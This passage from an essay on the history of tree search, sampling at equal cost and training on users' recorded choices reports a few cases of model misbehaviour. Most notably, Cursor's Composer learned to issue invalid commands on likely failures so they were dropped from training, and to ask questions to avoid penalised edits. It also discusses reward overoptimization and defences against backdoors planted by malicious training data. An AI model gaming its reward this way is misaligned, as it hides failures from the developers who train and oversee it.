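JD-P recognised that the checks could fail. He wrote that aligning the agent with human values depended partly on training a model to write tests that don't reward satisfying the letter of a goal while missing its point. He also worried about hidden behaviour that malicious training data might have planted. One of his defences was to add a tree search that randomly reverses its questions, so that "yes" is sometimes the good answer and sometimes the bad one. This would make it harder for an attacker to train in a fixed wrong answer. He proposed using models from different providers as judges for the same reason.

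The specification is a design and contains no test results, but comments in the later program describe problems with earlier versions. The agent often tried to mark tasks as finished too soon, so JD-P required it to pass tests first. It could also get stuck trying to resolve the same task repeatedly.

JD-P's solution was a tree of smaller agents. Each is called much like a function in a program, with one task, a time limit and a fixed description of the result it must return. An agent could no longer change its goal in the middle of a task, but JD-P accepted this limit because it made planning more orderly. The system, which descended from Loom, therefore ruled out the changes of purpose that janus had relied on.

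The planned source of training data also changed, from a person's choices among branches in 2023 to synthetic data and data the agent collects while teaching itself new tasks in the 2024 specification.

### "Let's think step by step"

People who already used tools like Loom built MiniHF and weave-agent. The clearest sign of influence on outside researchers involves a prompt rather than a search method.

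In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell, whose branching interface closely matched Loom, discussed how to make GPT-3 reason before it answers. One of their prompts, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps," gets the model to write out intermediate results before giving the answer.

A year later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues published *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), which made the phrase "Let's think step by step" famous. They also tested other phrases on arithmetic problems, including Reynolds and McDonell's, which they credited to the 2021 paper, noting that it hadn't been measured there. Reynolds and McDonell's phrase did far better than asking for the answer directly, though somewhat worse than their own phrase.

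Kojima and colleagues tested a sentence from Reynolds and McDonell, which is a stronger link than an entry in a list of related work. But they used the sentence for comparison and didn't present it as the source of their own phrase. Earlier in 2022, Wei and others had shown that examples with written-out reasoning improve a model's answers.

In 2023, when step-by-step prompting was already well known, janus claimed to have described it in 2020. The 2021 paper shows that people working with a Loom-like interface were using the method before either 2022 paper. This makes janus's date, some months earlier, believable but doesn't prove it.

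Step-by-step prompting matters for tree search because a program can evaluate intermediate steps only if the model writes them down. Loom users may have discovered its value by noticing that branches in which the model reasons first tend to end better, but this is a guess, and someone pressing a retry button could have noticed the same thing.

### The objection from chess and Go

One reader of the early writing on language models as multiverse generators found the idea natural and Loom interesting, but doubted that the framing added much, since many systems have branches. A chess program scores each possible move, and the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities would work on those scores too. Choosing moves at random with those probabilities would also produce a tree of possible games. The reader suspected that the idea seemed deeper for language models mostly because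 people are good at reading meaning into text.

DeepMind's Go and chess programs used tree search with a learned value function years before Loom, which supports this objection.

Branches in a chess tree sometimes rejoin, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. In a tree of text, each node holds everything written so far, so branches with different wording never meet unless a writer joins them by hand. This difference matters little for an automatic search.

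Loom's users have a better reply, which is that a story has no rule for what counts as winning. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from the results because the rules decide who has won. For a story, somebody has to supply the standard. In Loom, people could watch themselves supply it and sometimes change it partway through, which has no equivalent in chess.

They could also point to what they learned about the models, such as how little variety tuned models offer, which doesn't follow from the theory of games. But OpenAI's researchers learned the value of varied candidates from their own maths experiments. Other people could run their own experiments to discover anything new that Loom's users had learned about language models.

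## 2024 to 2026: tree search against plain sampling at equal cost

By 2024, several programs could build a tree of text and choose among its branches, but it was unclear whether this was worth the extra computation. Tree of Thoughts had beaten 100 plain attempts on the Game of 24 at about the same price per solved puzzle. On school maths, Feng and colleagues had found no real advantage for tree search once plain sampling used as many tokens. Researchers then began to compare the two methods more carefully, and within a year a new kind of model was doing part of the searching itself.

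### Counting the whole cost

*SETS* (2025), which presents a way for models to check and correct their own answers, defines a fair test roughly as one that compares methods at the same compute budget, each using the settings that work best within it. The budget can be in tokens, money or arithmetic operations, and it has to include the scorer's calls, because a tree search usually calls the scorer far more often than best-of-n does.

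In a hypothetical example, a solution has five steps of 100 tokens each, and a complete solution has a 5% chance of being right. A tree search draws 20 candidates at every step and solves 75% of problems. It writes 10,000 tokens per problem, the same as 20 complete solutions. If the scorer always recognises a correct solution, best-of-20 solves 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, of problems, so the search seems to win.

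The scorer also has to process input tokens, though. Suppose each call includes 300 tokens of instructions and problem text, plus the solution so far. The search makes 100 calls averaging 600 tokens each, while best-of-20 makes 20 calls of 800 tokens each.

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens the scorer reads | Total | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 10,000 | 16,000 | 26,000 | 64% |
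| Tree search | 10,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 75% |
| Best of 53 | 26,500 | 42,400 | 68,900 | 93% |

Plain sampling can write and score 53 solutions with as many tokens as the search uses, and it then wins easily. But if the scorer keeps text it has already processed in memory, it reads each new step only once. Best-of-20 and the search then both use 20,300 tokens, and the search is ahead again. The 93% also overstates how well sampling does, because real problems differ in difficulty and extra attempts help little on the hardest ones.

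### Scoring one step at a time

A process reward model is a verifier that scores each step of a solution as well as the finished answer. Early versions learned from steps that people had marked right or wrong. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, from work at Google DeepMind, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer on a public collection of such marks. The marked steps came from GPT-4, while their own model was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and even best-of-n sampling easily exploited the scorer's mistakes.

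Researchers switched to a method that needs no human labels. A program takes an unfinished solution, has the model complete it several times, and records how often the final answer is right. If six of eight completions starting after the second step are right, but only one of eight starting after the third, the third step probably contains the mistake. The scorer learns to predict these success rates.

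This makes it a value function much like the one Feng and colleagues trained, so a correct step gets a low score if the model usually fails to reach the right answer from there. Such a score may be more useful for search than a judgment of whether the step is correct, but it makes the scorer specific to one model.

### Search wins on small budgets

Snell and colleagues tested search on 500 competition-style maths problems, with budgets of up to 256 answers per problem. They mainly used beam search guided by the step scorer. With a budget of 16, for example, the program could draw 16 first steps, keep the best four, draw four continuations of each, and repeat until it had 16 finished solutions. Best-of-n used the same scorer on complete solutions.

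At small budgets, beam search did much better than best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at larger budgets it often fell behind. A more compute-intensive version of beam search wrote up to three further steps before scoring each candidate, which Snell and colleagues describe as a form of MCTS without the random exploration. It generally did worst of the three.

They blamed the scorer. Some searches ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long, apparently because such texts scored well. This is reward overoptimization again, and it happens sooner with a stronger search.

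The results also depended on problem difficulty. On easier problems, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while on fairly hard ones it consistently beat best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems. When the researchers picked the best method for each difficulty level, 16 answers did nearly as well as 64 with best-of-n.

That saving of 48 answers doesn't count the 2,048 answers they sampled for each problem to rate its difficulty. They acknowledged this and argued that a practical system could reuse the same computation for the search. Their budget also counted only sampled answers, not calls to the scorer. The trend across budgets is probably more reliable than the size of the saving.

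They also trained a version of the model to revise its own answers. A chain of revisions narrowly beat the same number of independent attempts. But the model revised about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the program had to choose from the whole chain instead of taking the last answer. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, and a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones.

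### What plain sampling can reach

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much independent attempts can achieve. They split best-of-n performance into coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and precision, the ability to identify a correct attempt.

Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, kept rising over thousands of samples. On 128 competition maths problems, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem and 98.4% with 10,000. A model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Much of that gain was probably luck, because many maths answers are small whole numbers that 10,000 guesses will often include.

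Finding the correct attempt was harder. Majority voting and a reward model both stopped improving at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than half of the problems, the samples included a correct answer that no selection method chose. Majority voting can't find a rare correct answer because it gets few votes.

Results looked better on programming tasks because tests can check the code. On a set of real bug reports, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a cheap open model, fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Brown and colleagues also found that five attempts per bug with the cheap model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

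These figures count a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug wouldn't have those tests and would need another way to choose among the attempts, and the $10.80 doesn't include the cost of that. The tests were also unreliable for about 11% of the bug reports, giving inconsistent results on the same code. In a set of competition programming problems, the researchers checked 122 and found 35 whose tests rejected solutions listed as correct.

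Brown and colleagues cite a software package for evaluating language models whose 24 authors include Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, who had described the branching interface Loom in 2021. The package has nothing to do with choosing branches, so the citation is evidence of contact between the two communities but not of a transfer of method.

### How accurate the judge has to be

If the scorer limits search, we should be able to measure how good it has to be. Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured this in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* with a judge whose accuracy they could set. The judge had access to the right answer, but it reported the true score only with a chosen probability and otherwise reported the opposite.

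The experiments compared best-of-5, tree search and repeated correction of one answer on school maths and database queries, using CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters, to write the answers. Tree search did worst when the judge was right at most 80% of the time. Its results rose sharply when the judge's accuracy reached 90%, and it overtook the simpler methods only at that point.

Best-of-n sampling makes one choice at the end, whereas tree search depends on a series of choices. If a search needs five correct judgements and can't recover from a mistake, it gets all five right 33% of the time with an 80% accurate judge and 59% of the time with a 90% accurate one. Chen and colleagues saw something like this in their error analysis. When an unfinished program mistakenly got a high score, the search committed to it and hardly explored anything else.

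Real models were mostly less accurate judges. Chen and colleagues asked each one whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, much as MiniHF's evaluator did. Given one right and one wrong database query, GPT-4 scored the right one higher about 76% of the time. On school maths its accuracy was 94%, but they considered GPT-4 too expensive for the full experiments.

When GPT-3.5 was the judge, letting it see whether a program ran and what it returned raised its accuracy on one set of database questions from 67% to 90%. Even so, tree search with real judges never did significantly better than best-of-5. On the harder database questions, tree search with the improved GPT-3.5 judge took 263 seconds per question, while best-of-5 took 18. In 263 seconds, best-of-n could have judged roughly 70 programs.

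Models have improved a lot since these experiments, so the finding that judges fall short of the 90% threshold is less likely to hold for newer models than the threshold itself. Even with a perfect judge, tree search wasn't clearly better overall. Its accuracy on the easier database questions was 76.2%, compared with 71.0% for best-of-5, but its gain on the other tasks wasn't statistically significant.

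### Search inside a single output

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described a different way to use more computation. The company's researchers had first tried the methods above and given up on them.

They found three problems with process reward models. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a model that trains against a learned scorer ends up exploiting it, and retraining the scorer takes a lot of compute.

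DeepSeek's researchers had also hoped that MCTS would let the model improve by learning from its own searches, as Feng and colleagues' small model had. There are vastly more possible token sequences than positions a chess program considers, so they limited how far the search could expand each node. That limit could leave the model stuck in a local optimum, a solution that beats similar ones but isn't the best. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, the other obstacle was the value model, which had to judge very small pieces of text and was hard to train, so the cycle of improvement never started. DeepSeek's researchers cautioned that their failures don't prove that either method can't work.

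The method that worked used reinforcement learning with a very simple score. They started from a base model and trained it on questions with checkable answers, such as maths and programming problems. For every question, the model wrote 16 complete solutions. A program checked the final answers and the format, and nothing judged the reasoning in between. Training then made the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely, by an amount that depended on the rest of the group:

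advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 solutions follow the format, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

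In Loom's terms, the training program generates 16 branches for each question and scores them, but it uses the scores to change the model instead of the text. With 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, DeepSeek's program scored about 5.3 million solutions. Searching still costs money, but the developer pays much of it in advance and spreads it over everyone who later uses the model.

During training, the model's outputs grew longer, and it began to check its work, abandon an approach and try another within the same answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the finished model's reasoning, phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often appear at these points. On AIME, a competition for strong American school students, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

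When a tree search deletes a failed branch, the model writes the next one without that text in its context. In a long reasoning run, the failed attempt stays in the context, so the model can learn from it but can also get stuck on it. A Loom user's position is similar to the long reasoning run, because they remember the branches they rejected.

DeepSeek's researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, on competition problems from 2024. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a vote over 16 of its answers, about 11,400 tokens in total, barely improved on that. Comparing the models at similar token totals is the right approach, but they also differ in other ways. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base as R1, solved 39.2% of the AIME problems in one attempt, and R1 solved 79.8%, but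 the researchers didn't report V3's score with as many tokens as R1.

Sampling still helped the new model. R1 solved 90.0% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, and voting raised its score from 79.8% to 86.7%, about two thirds of the possible gain. Voting had achieved a much smaller share for the Llama model that Brown and colleagues tested, probably because R1's correct answers were common enough to win a vote.

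Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared two ways of using a single model, s1.1-32B. It either reasoned in one long run of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens or produced several fixed-length runs in parallel, with the answer chosen by vote. For the same number of tokens, one long run was more accurate, but parallel runs reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. The better method therefore depends on whether the user is short of money or time.

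R1 has only a slight connection to the earlier steering tools. DeepSeek's researchers mention the prompt "Let's think step by step" as an early way to get models to reason, and credit it to Kojima and colleagues, who had tested Reynolds and McDonell's phrase alongside their own. R1's reinforcement learning has no documented connection to Loom.

### Repair an answer or start again

Work on explicit search continued after models began to reason at length. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company Sakana AI criticized standard MCTS for allowing only a fixed number of branches at each point, often five. Best-of-n works because a model can always write something new, and a fixed number of branches loses that advantage.

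In adaptive-branching MCTS, every node is a complete answer, such as a program, and its score is the share of example tests it passes. From any point, the search can write a new answer or refine an existing one using its test results. It chooses between these options by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over the score each option might produce, draws one random number from each distribution, and takes the option with the larger number. An option with little data has a wide distribution, so it is still chosen sometimes.

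In the simplest version, each distribution has two parameters that start at 0.5. The program adds each observed score to the first parameter and 1 minus the score to the second. Suppose three fresh attempts score 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The parameters for "start again" become 1.5 and 2.5, which gives that distribution an average of 0.375. Then one refinement of the best attempt scores 0.9. The parameters for "refine" become 1.4 and 0.6, which gives an average of 0.7. With these values, the program refines about four times in five and otherwise starts again.

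Misaki and colleagues tested adaptive versions of MCTS on competition programming problems, with up to 128 calls to GPT-4o or 512 to DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, the adaptive versions beat best-of-n and standard MCTS at most budgets. With DeepSeek-V3, they did so only after 64 calls. Given enough calls, one adaptive version also beat best-of-n on each of three easier tasks from a machine learning benchmark, while another fell slightly behind on one of them.

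They equalised the number of calls, but not the cost, because a call that refines an answer has to read the earlier answers and their test results. If the problem and each program take 500 tokens and the feedback on each program takes 200, a fresh attempt reads 500 tokens and a refinement of a third-generation answer reads 2,600. The advantage over best-of-n would shrink somewhat if they counted these extra tokens. The method also needs a reliable scorer, as they acknowledge, and the programming problems come from the same benchmark in which Brown and colleagues found tests that reject correct solutions.

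janus had also refused to fix the number of continuations in advance, stopping as soon as one was good enough. Misaki and colleagues give a different origin for the idea, though. They compare their method with progressive widening, a technique from 2007 work on the game of Go in which a point gets more branches the more often the search visits it. Their version uses the scores instead of the number of visits.

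### Comparing whole lines of reasoning

In February 2026, Land, an independent researcher, reported a score of 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the grid puzzles that Redwood Research had worked on (*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*). The best single models scored about 54%. Land had existing models work on each puzzle separately through text, images and code. A judge model then read all the candidates' reasoning in one long prompt and compared them.

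The judge can pick an answer that only a few candidates reached if their reasoning is better, which addresses the weakness Brown and colleagues found in voting.

The system cost $38.99 per puzzle. Land's headline comparison gives no costs for the single models, so it doesn't show whether the search was better value than more attempts with one of them. By July 2026, newer models had passed the system's score.

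Land also found that repeatedly refining the candidates made results worse because the candidates became more alike. Misaki and colleagues had found refinement useful, but their program could use test results to guide it. Without reliable outside feedback, refinement may mostly pull candidates towards answers the model already tends to produce.

### When the candidates are all alike

Choosing among candidates helps only if they differ. Loom's users preferred base models for this reason, and Yang and colleagues later measured how much tuning narrows the range of outputs. Suppose a base model's answers have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a tuned model's have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A single answer from the tuned model is usually better. If a perfect selector picks the best of n answers from each model, the two are about equal at 13 candidates,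 and the base model is better beyond that. If the selector's score has a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, the base model doesn't catch up until each model generates well over 1,000 candidates.

This may explain why janus and most other users wanted different models. Someone who reads many continuations with a clear sense of what they want benefits from a wide spread, while someone who takes the first answer benefits from a high average.

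Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied samples. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that this hardly works on tuned models, because they give nearly the same output at every temperature, and that best-of-n therefore loses much of its value. The note offers no measurements. *PRISM* (2026) cites evidence that the loss of variety comes partly from the training data and the model's weights, which would explain why changing a sampling setting can't restore it.

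The problem also affects training. If a model's 16 attempts at a question are all variations on one solution, they will tend to be all right or all wrong, and under DeepSeek's formula the model then learns nothing from them. *PRISM* proposes a training method that lets a user or a training program draw out different correct answers on demand. Its developers report that, in maths and programming, this kept attempts varied during reinforcement learning, whereas the standard preparation led to a collapse in variety.

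Verbalized sampling is a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model to write several answers in one response, with a probability for each, instead of asking for one answer many times. Tree of Thoughts had already prompted the model to list different next steps in one response.

The probabilities in verbalized sampling may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares it with asking for all the answers at once, on questions that have many good answers. It measures coverage, meaning how much of the range of good answers a list contains. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% and the original verbalized prompt 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Part of the gap came from the placement of the instructions in the prompt. With the same placement as the plain request, verbalized sampling did slightly better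 on Llama (93.8%) but still worse on GPT-4o (87.2%).

janus had explained the preference for base models in *Cyborgism* in early 2023. *PRISM* credits the observation that tuned models lose variety to papers from 2024 and 2025, and *Generative AI mode collapse* doesn't mention Loom. Anyone who samples a tuned model 20 times can notice the problem, so these researchers had no need to learn it from Loom's users.

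## 2023 to 2026: users' recorded choices as a training signal

The automatic selectors described so far were based on hired labellers' judgements, answers that a program could check, or another model's judgement. Meanwhile, millions of people were accepting, rejecting and regenerating model output every day, and the software logged their choices. Companies began to train on these logs. *Cyborgism* had anticipated that people would collect and automate the choices of those who steer models, but the companies that did so made chatbots and code editors rather than writing tools.

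### What one choice is worth

When a Loom user reads eight continuations of the same text and carries on from one of them, the saved tree contains seven comparisons, each between the chosen continuation and a rejected sibling. Because all eight follow the same text, the reason for the choice must come from the continuations or the user. Ten such choices give seventy comparisons without anyone having to ask the user anything.

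These seventy comparisons are worth less than seventy separate judgements. If a reward model gives all eight candidates the same score, the Bradley-Terry model treats each comparison as a coin flip. Seven independent comparisons would all favour one particular candidate once in 128 times, which is 7 bits of evidence. But the chance of a user picking that candidate from the eight is one in eight, or 3 bits. Training on the pairs as if they were independent therefore overcounts the evidence. The usual remedy is to treat the whole choice as one event:

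P(candidate i chosen) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_8))

With only two candidates, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Similarly, *TPO*, a method for training on trees of model-generated answers, learns from a ranked list of all the answers in a tree instead of sampling pairs from it, as earlier methods did.

Even the 3-bit figure assumes that the user read all eight branches. A user who takes the third because it is good enough has rejected two and never read the other five, but the saved tree is the same as if they had read all eight.

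Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at about $500,000. He also describes an interface from Anthropic's early work in which a labeller chats with a model and picks the better of two replies. When labellers judge every reply, the conversation normally continues from the one they picked. This resembles Loom, but with only two branches at each step and no way to go back. Midjourney and most other popular image generators offer several pictures for each request, and Lambert says the companies train on which one the user selects.

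He also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers, since people tend to like being agreed with. A Loom user always writes the prompt and judges the answers.

### The retry button at Chai

Chai is an app in which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the app's logs instead of hiring labellers. The logs recorded whether users replied, whether they asked the bot to regenerate its message, and how many stars they gave when prompted for a rating. The ratings were the least useful signal, perhaps because 84.3% of them were the maximum.

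The other two signals became yes-or-no labels. A message counted as good under the first if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, and under the second if the user didn't ask for a replacement. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, used best-of-four sampling at every turn, with a 124-million-parameter reward model scoring the candidates.

To test this, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users either the plain chatbot or the chatbot with one of three reward models, and followed them for 30 days. They planned for at least 10,000 users in each group. All changes below are relative to the plain chatbot.

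| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continuation made conversations longest, but selecting against retries increased retention about twice as much as selecting for continuation did, while barely lengthening conversations. Combining the labels gave the highest retention, although its lead over selecting against retries alone is within the margin of error, about 4.5 points for each figure.

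A retry may be a better signal than the end of a conversation because it is deliberate. The user has read the message and wants a different one. Janus steered AI Dungeon in 2020 by retrying in this way. A conversation can end because the reply was dull or for reasons unrelated to the reply.

After a retry, there are two replies to the same message, and the user has rejected the first. Irvine and colleagues labelled the rejected reply as bad and every reply without a retry as good, but didn't compare the two replies directly.

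They also found that adding training data helped more than enlarging the reward model. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times larger added about 5. This favours companies with many users, since every conversation adds examples.

These are the company's own numbers, and they are rougher than they look in the table. Irvine and colleagues don't give the share of users who stayed with the plain chatbot, so a 30.3% gain could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 1% to 1.3%. Their headline claim of up to 70% longer conversations is higher than any figure in their tables, and the text still has an "X" in several places where a number should be.

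Meta, which offers similar characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, relied less on such signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found them noisy even after extensive filtering and used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward. They tried five user signals and kept two, the probability that the user continues within ten minutes and the probability of a thumbs-up, but used these only to help select training examples. They consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning. Meta reports that seven of the eight models released after the launch increased engagement in week-long tests. The annotators' comparisons probably account for most of that increase.

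### Accepted and rejected code

A code editor that suggests the next few lines can record whether the programmer accepts each suggestion or keeps typing. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used such records from GitHub Copilot, covering 535 programmers and 168,000 suggestions, to predict which suggestions people would reject. In a test on past data, their program could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. GitHub later put a minimal version of the method into Copilot.

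Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, went further and trained the model itself on the responses. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit, runs on every keystroke and handles over 400 million requests a day. The aim was a model that makes no suggestion when it can't predict what the programmer will do next (Jain et al., 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

A simplified version of the reward shows how this works. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

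0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Three rejections cancel out one acceptance, and Cursor can set any other ratio by changing the two numbers. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further ones elsewhere in the code.

The training method works only with responses to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to give each new version to Tab's users, who in effect do the labellers' job, before it can train the next. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

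Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If programmers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75. That spares them many interruptions, but the figures don't show that the suggestions got better, since a model that only learned when not to make a suggestion could produce the same result.

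In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These are again the company's own figures, and they are much smaller than Chai's.

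Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training process. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the failures out of the training data. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it computed the reward.

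Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain. But complaints help only if the reward reflects them. The broken commands kept the evidence of failure out of training, and Cursor's staff noticed the clarifying questions by monitoring how often the model made edits. Both are cases of reward overoptimization, with the reward based on users' behaviour instead of a labeller's judgement.

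### Preferences collected on a tree

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether the tree shape helps or hurts when people's choices on a tree are used to train a reward model. It compares two ways of building a preference dataset. In the usual way, a model writes complete answers independently, and pairs of them are compared. In the other, the model grows a tree of answers for each question, so that many answers share a beginning, and pairs of finished answers from the same tree are compared.

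Both datasets had about 20,000 pairs. Qiu and colleagues trained a reward model on each and used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter language model through reinforcement learning. The models trained with the tree-based reward model won 74% of comparisons on general conversation, 63% on school maths and 58% on summaries of dialogues, averaging 65%. A labeller who could skip the shared beginnings would also have about 21% less to read per answer.

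However, no users chose between branches. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and also judged the final contest, so the 65% mostly measures how well each dataset trained a model to match GPT-4's preferences. In theory, the method has an advantage only under some conditions, chiefly when the tasks are very diverse and comparisons are scarce. Under other assumptions, independent answers do as well or better.

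Loom trees seem to fit those favourable conditions, since one writer produces few comparisons on many subjects. But almost every choice in Loom is between unfinished texts, and Qiu and colleagues also found that reward models did better when trained on finished answers than when half or two thirds of the answers were incomplete.

They hope to get data from chat products, many of which now let users start a new branch by editing an earlier message. These branches would be harder to compare than Loom's because editing a message changes the question as well as the answer. A user may prefer the second branch because they asked a better question.

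### Has anyone trained on Loom trees?

There is no documented case of a laboratory or project training a model on trees that people made with Loom. The nearest case is *MiniHF*, which collects users' choices, but its published evaluator was trained on other data. A company could have trained on such trees without disclosing it.

The reasons may be practical. According to socketteer's guide, the alpha version of Loom saved data only on the user's computer, so there was no shared pool of users' choices like those at Chai and Cursor. Anyone who wanted the trees would have had to ask the writers for their unpublished drafts.

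There also wouldn't have been many comparisons to train on. By the earlier estimate, janus's longest branch alone could supply about 2,700. A thousand users with branches that long would supply 2.7 million, while Chai trained some of its reward models on 12 million labelled replies. A tree made with GPT-3 would also be of limited use for training a later model.

### What the logs leave out

Whether programmers accept a suggestion depends on what they are doing as well as on what they see. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review 1,096 of Copilot's suggestions and label what they had been doing at each one, choosing from a list of twelve states. Models predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time without these labels and 83.6% of the time with them. A programmer reading documentation may ignore a correct suggestion, which is then logged as a rejection.

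A lack of feedback is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a 2026 paper, points out that a user copies an answer only if they like it and also bother to act. Suppose users like 60% of answers and copy one in ten of those. The log shows 6 copies per 100 answers. Users liked 54 of the 94 answers that nobody copied, so treating them all as bad would be wrong more often than right. Loom has less of this problem because a writer has to choose a branch to continue.

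One could try to infer the reason for a user's choice from what they write next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of users' follow-up messages, as well as whether they were positive or negative, improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Recorded choices also leave out the writer's aim. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) links acceptance to how closely a suggestion resembles the code the developer eventually writes, which nobody knows when the suggestion appears. Similarly, the finished story in a saved Loom tree shows, in hindsight, why the writer wanted the mentor to be treacherous in chapter two. A reward model could be trained with the ending as an input, but the ending wouldn't exist yet when the model had to choose a paragraph for a new story.

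A user's recorded choices can contradict each other if the user's aim changes. A writer may choose one continuation, then return later and choose its sibling because the story is now about something else. Both choices were right when the writer made them, but a reward model trained on both would score the two passages equally.

People also make choices for reasons other than quality. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of programmers using Copilot, found that they often accepted a suggestion first and checked it later, which inflates acceptance rates. It recommended counting suggestions still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes, much as Cursor later did for Composer's edits. Mozannar and colleagues warned that using acceptance to decide which suggestion to show can favour fragments over complete pieces of code, presumably because there is less in a fragment to object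 to.

Chai's conversation label has a similar flaw. It would count against the last reply whether the user left because they had found what they came for or because they were disgusted. Selecting chatbots by this label rewards avoiding a satisfying ending and finishing each message with a question or a cliffhanger. Applied to Loom, the same label would give a low score to the last paragraph of every story that a writer finished.

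## 2025 to 2026: tree search over programs and experiments

Running code gives better and more direct evidence of its quality than a programmer's decision to accept it. Redwood Research's puzzle solver and Sakana AI's adaptive search had already chosen among short programs by their results on example tests. Other researchers applied the same idea to machine learning experiments and scientific software, where a run returns a measurement, such as a prediction error, instead of a pass or fail.

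A branch in Loom continues the text above it, and its value depends on an ending that hasn't been written yet. In a tree of programs, each node is a complete program, and its children are rewritten versions of it. The search can run any node to get its score, so it needs no value function, but a program with a poor score may be one change away from an excellent one. If a program crashes, the model can use the error message to repair it.

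### AIDE, step by step

AIDE is an agent that writes and improves machine learning programs. The company Weco AI released it in April 2024, and Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, set out the method in full. A user supplies a task, data and a measure of success. A fixed rule then decides which program the language model works on next:

1. Draft. Until the tree has a set number of first attempts, the model writes a new program from scratch.
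2. Debug. If a program has crashed, the model tries to repair it, up to a limited number of times.
3. Improve. Otherwise the model takes the best working program and makes one change to it, such as a different way of preparing the data.

After each step, AIDE runs the new program and stores it in the tree with its score. At the end it returns the program with the best score.

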